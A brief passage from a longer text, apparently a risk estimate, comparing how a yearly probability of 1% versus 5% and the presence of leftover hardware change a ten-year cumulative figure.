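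That yearly chance affects the ten-year figure more than the leftover hardware does. If it were 1% instead of 5%, the ten-year figure would be about 7% without the hardware and 12% with it.
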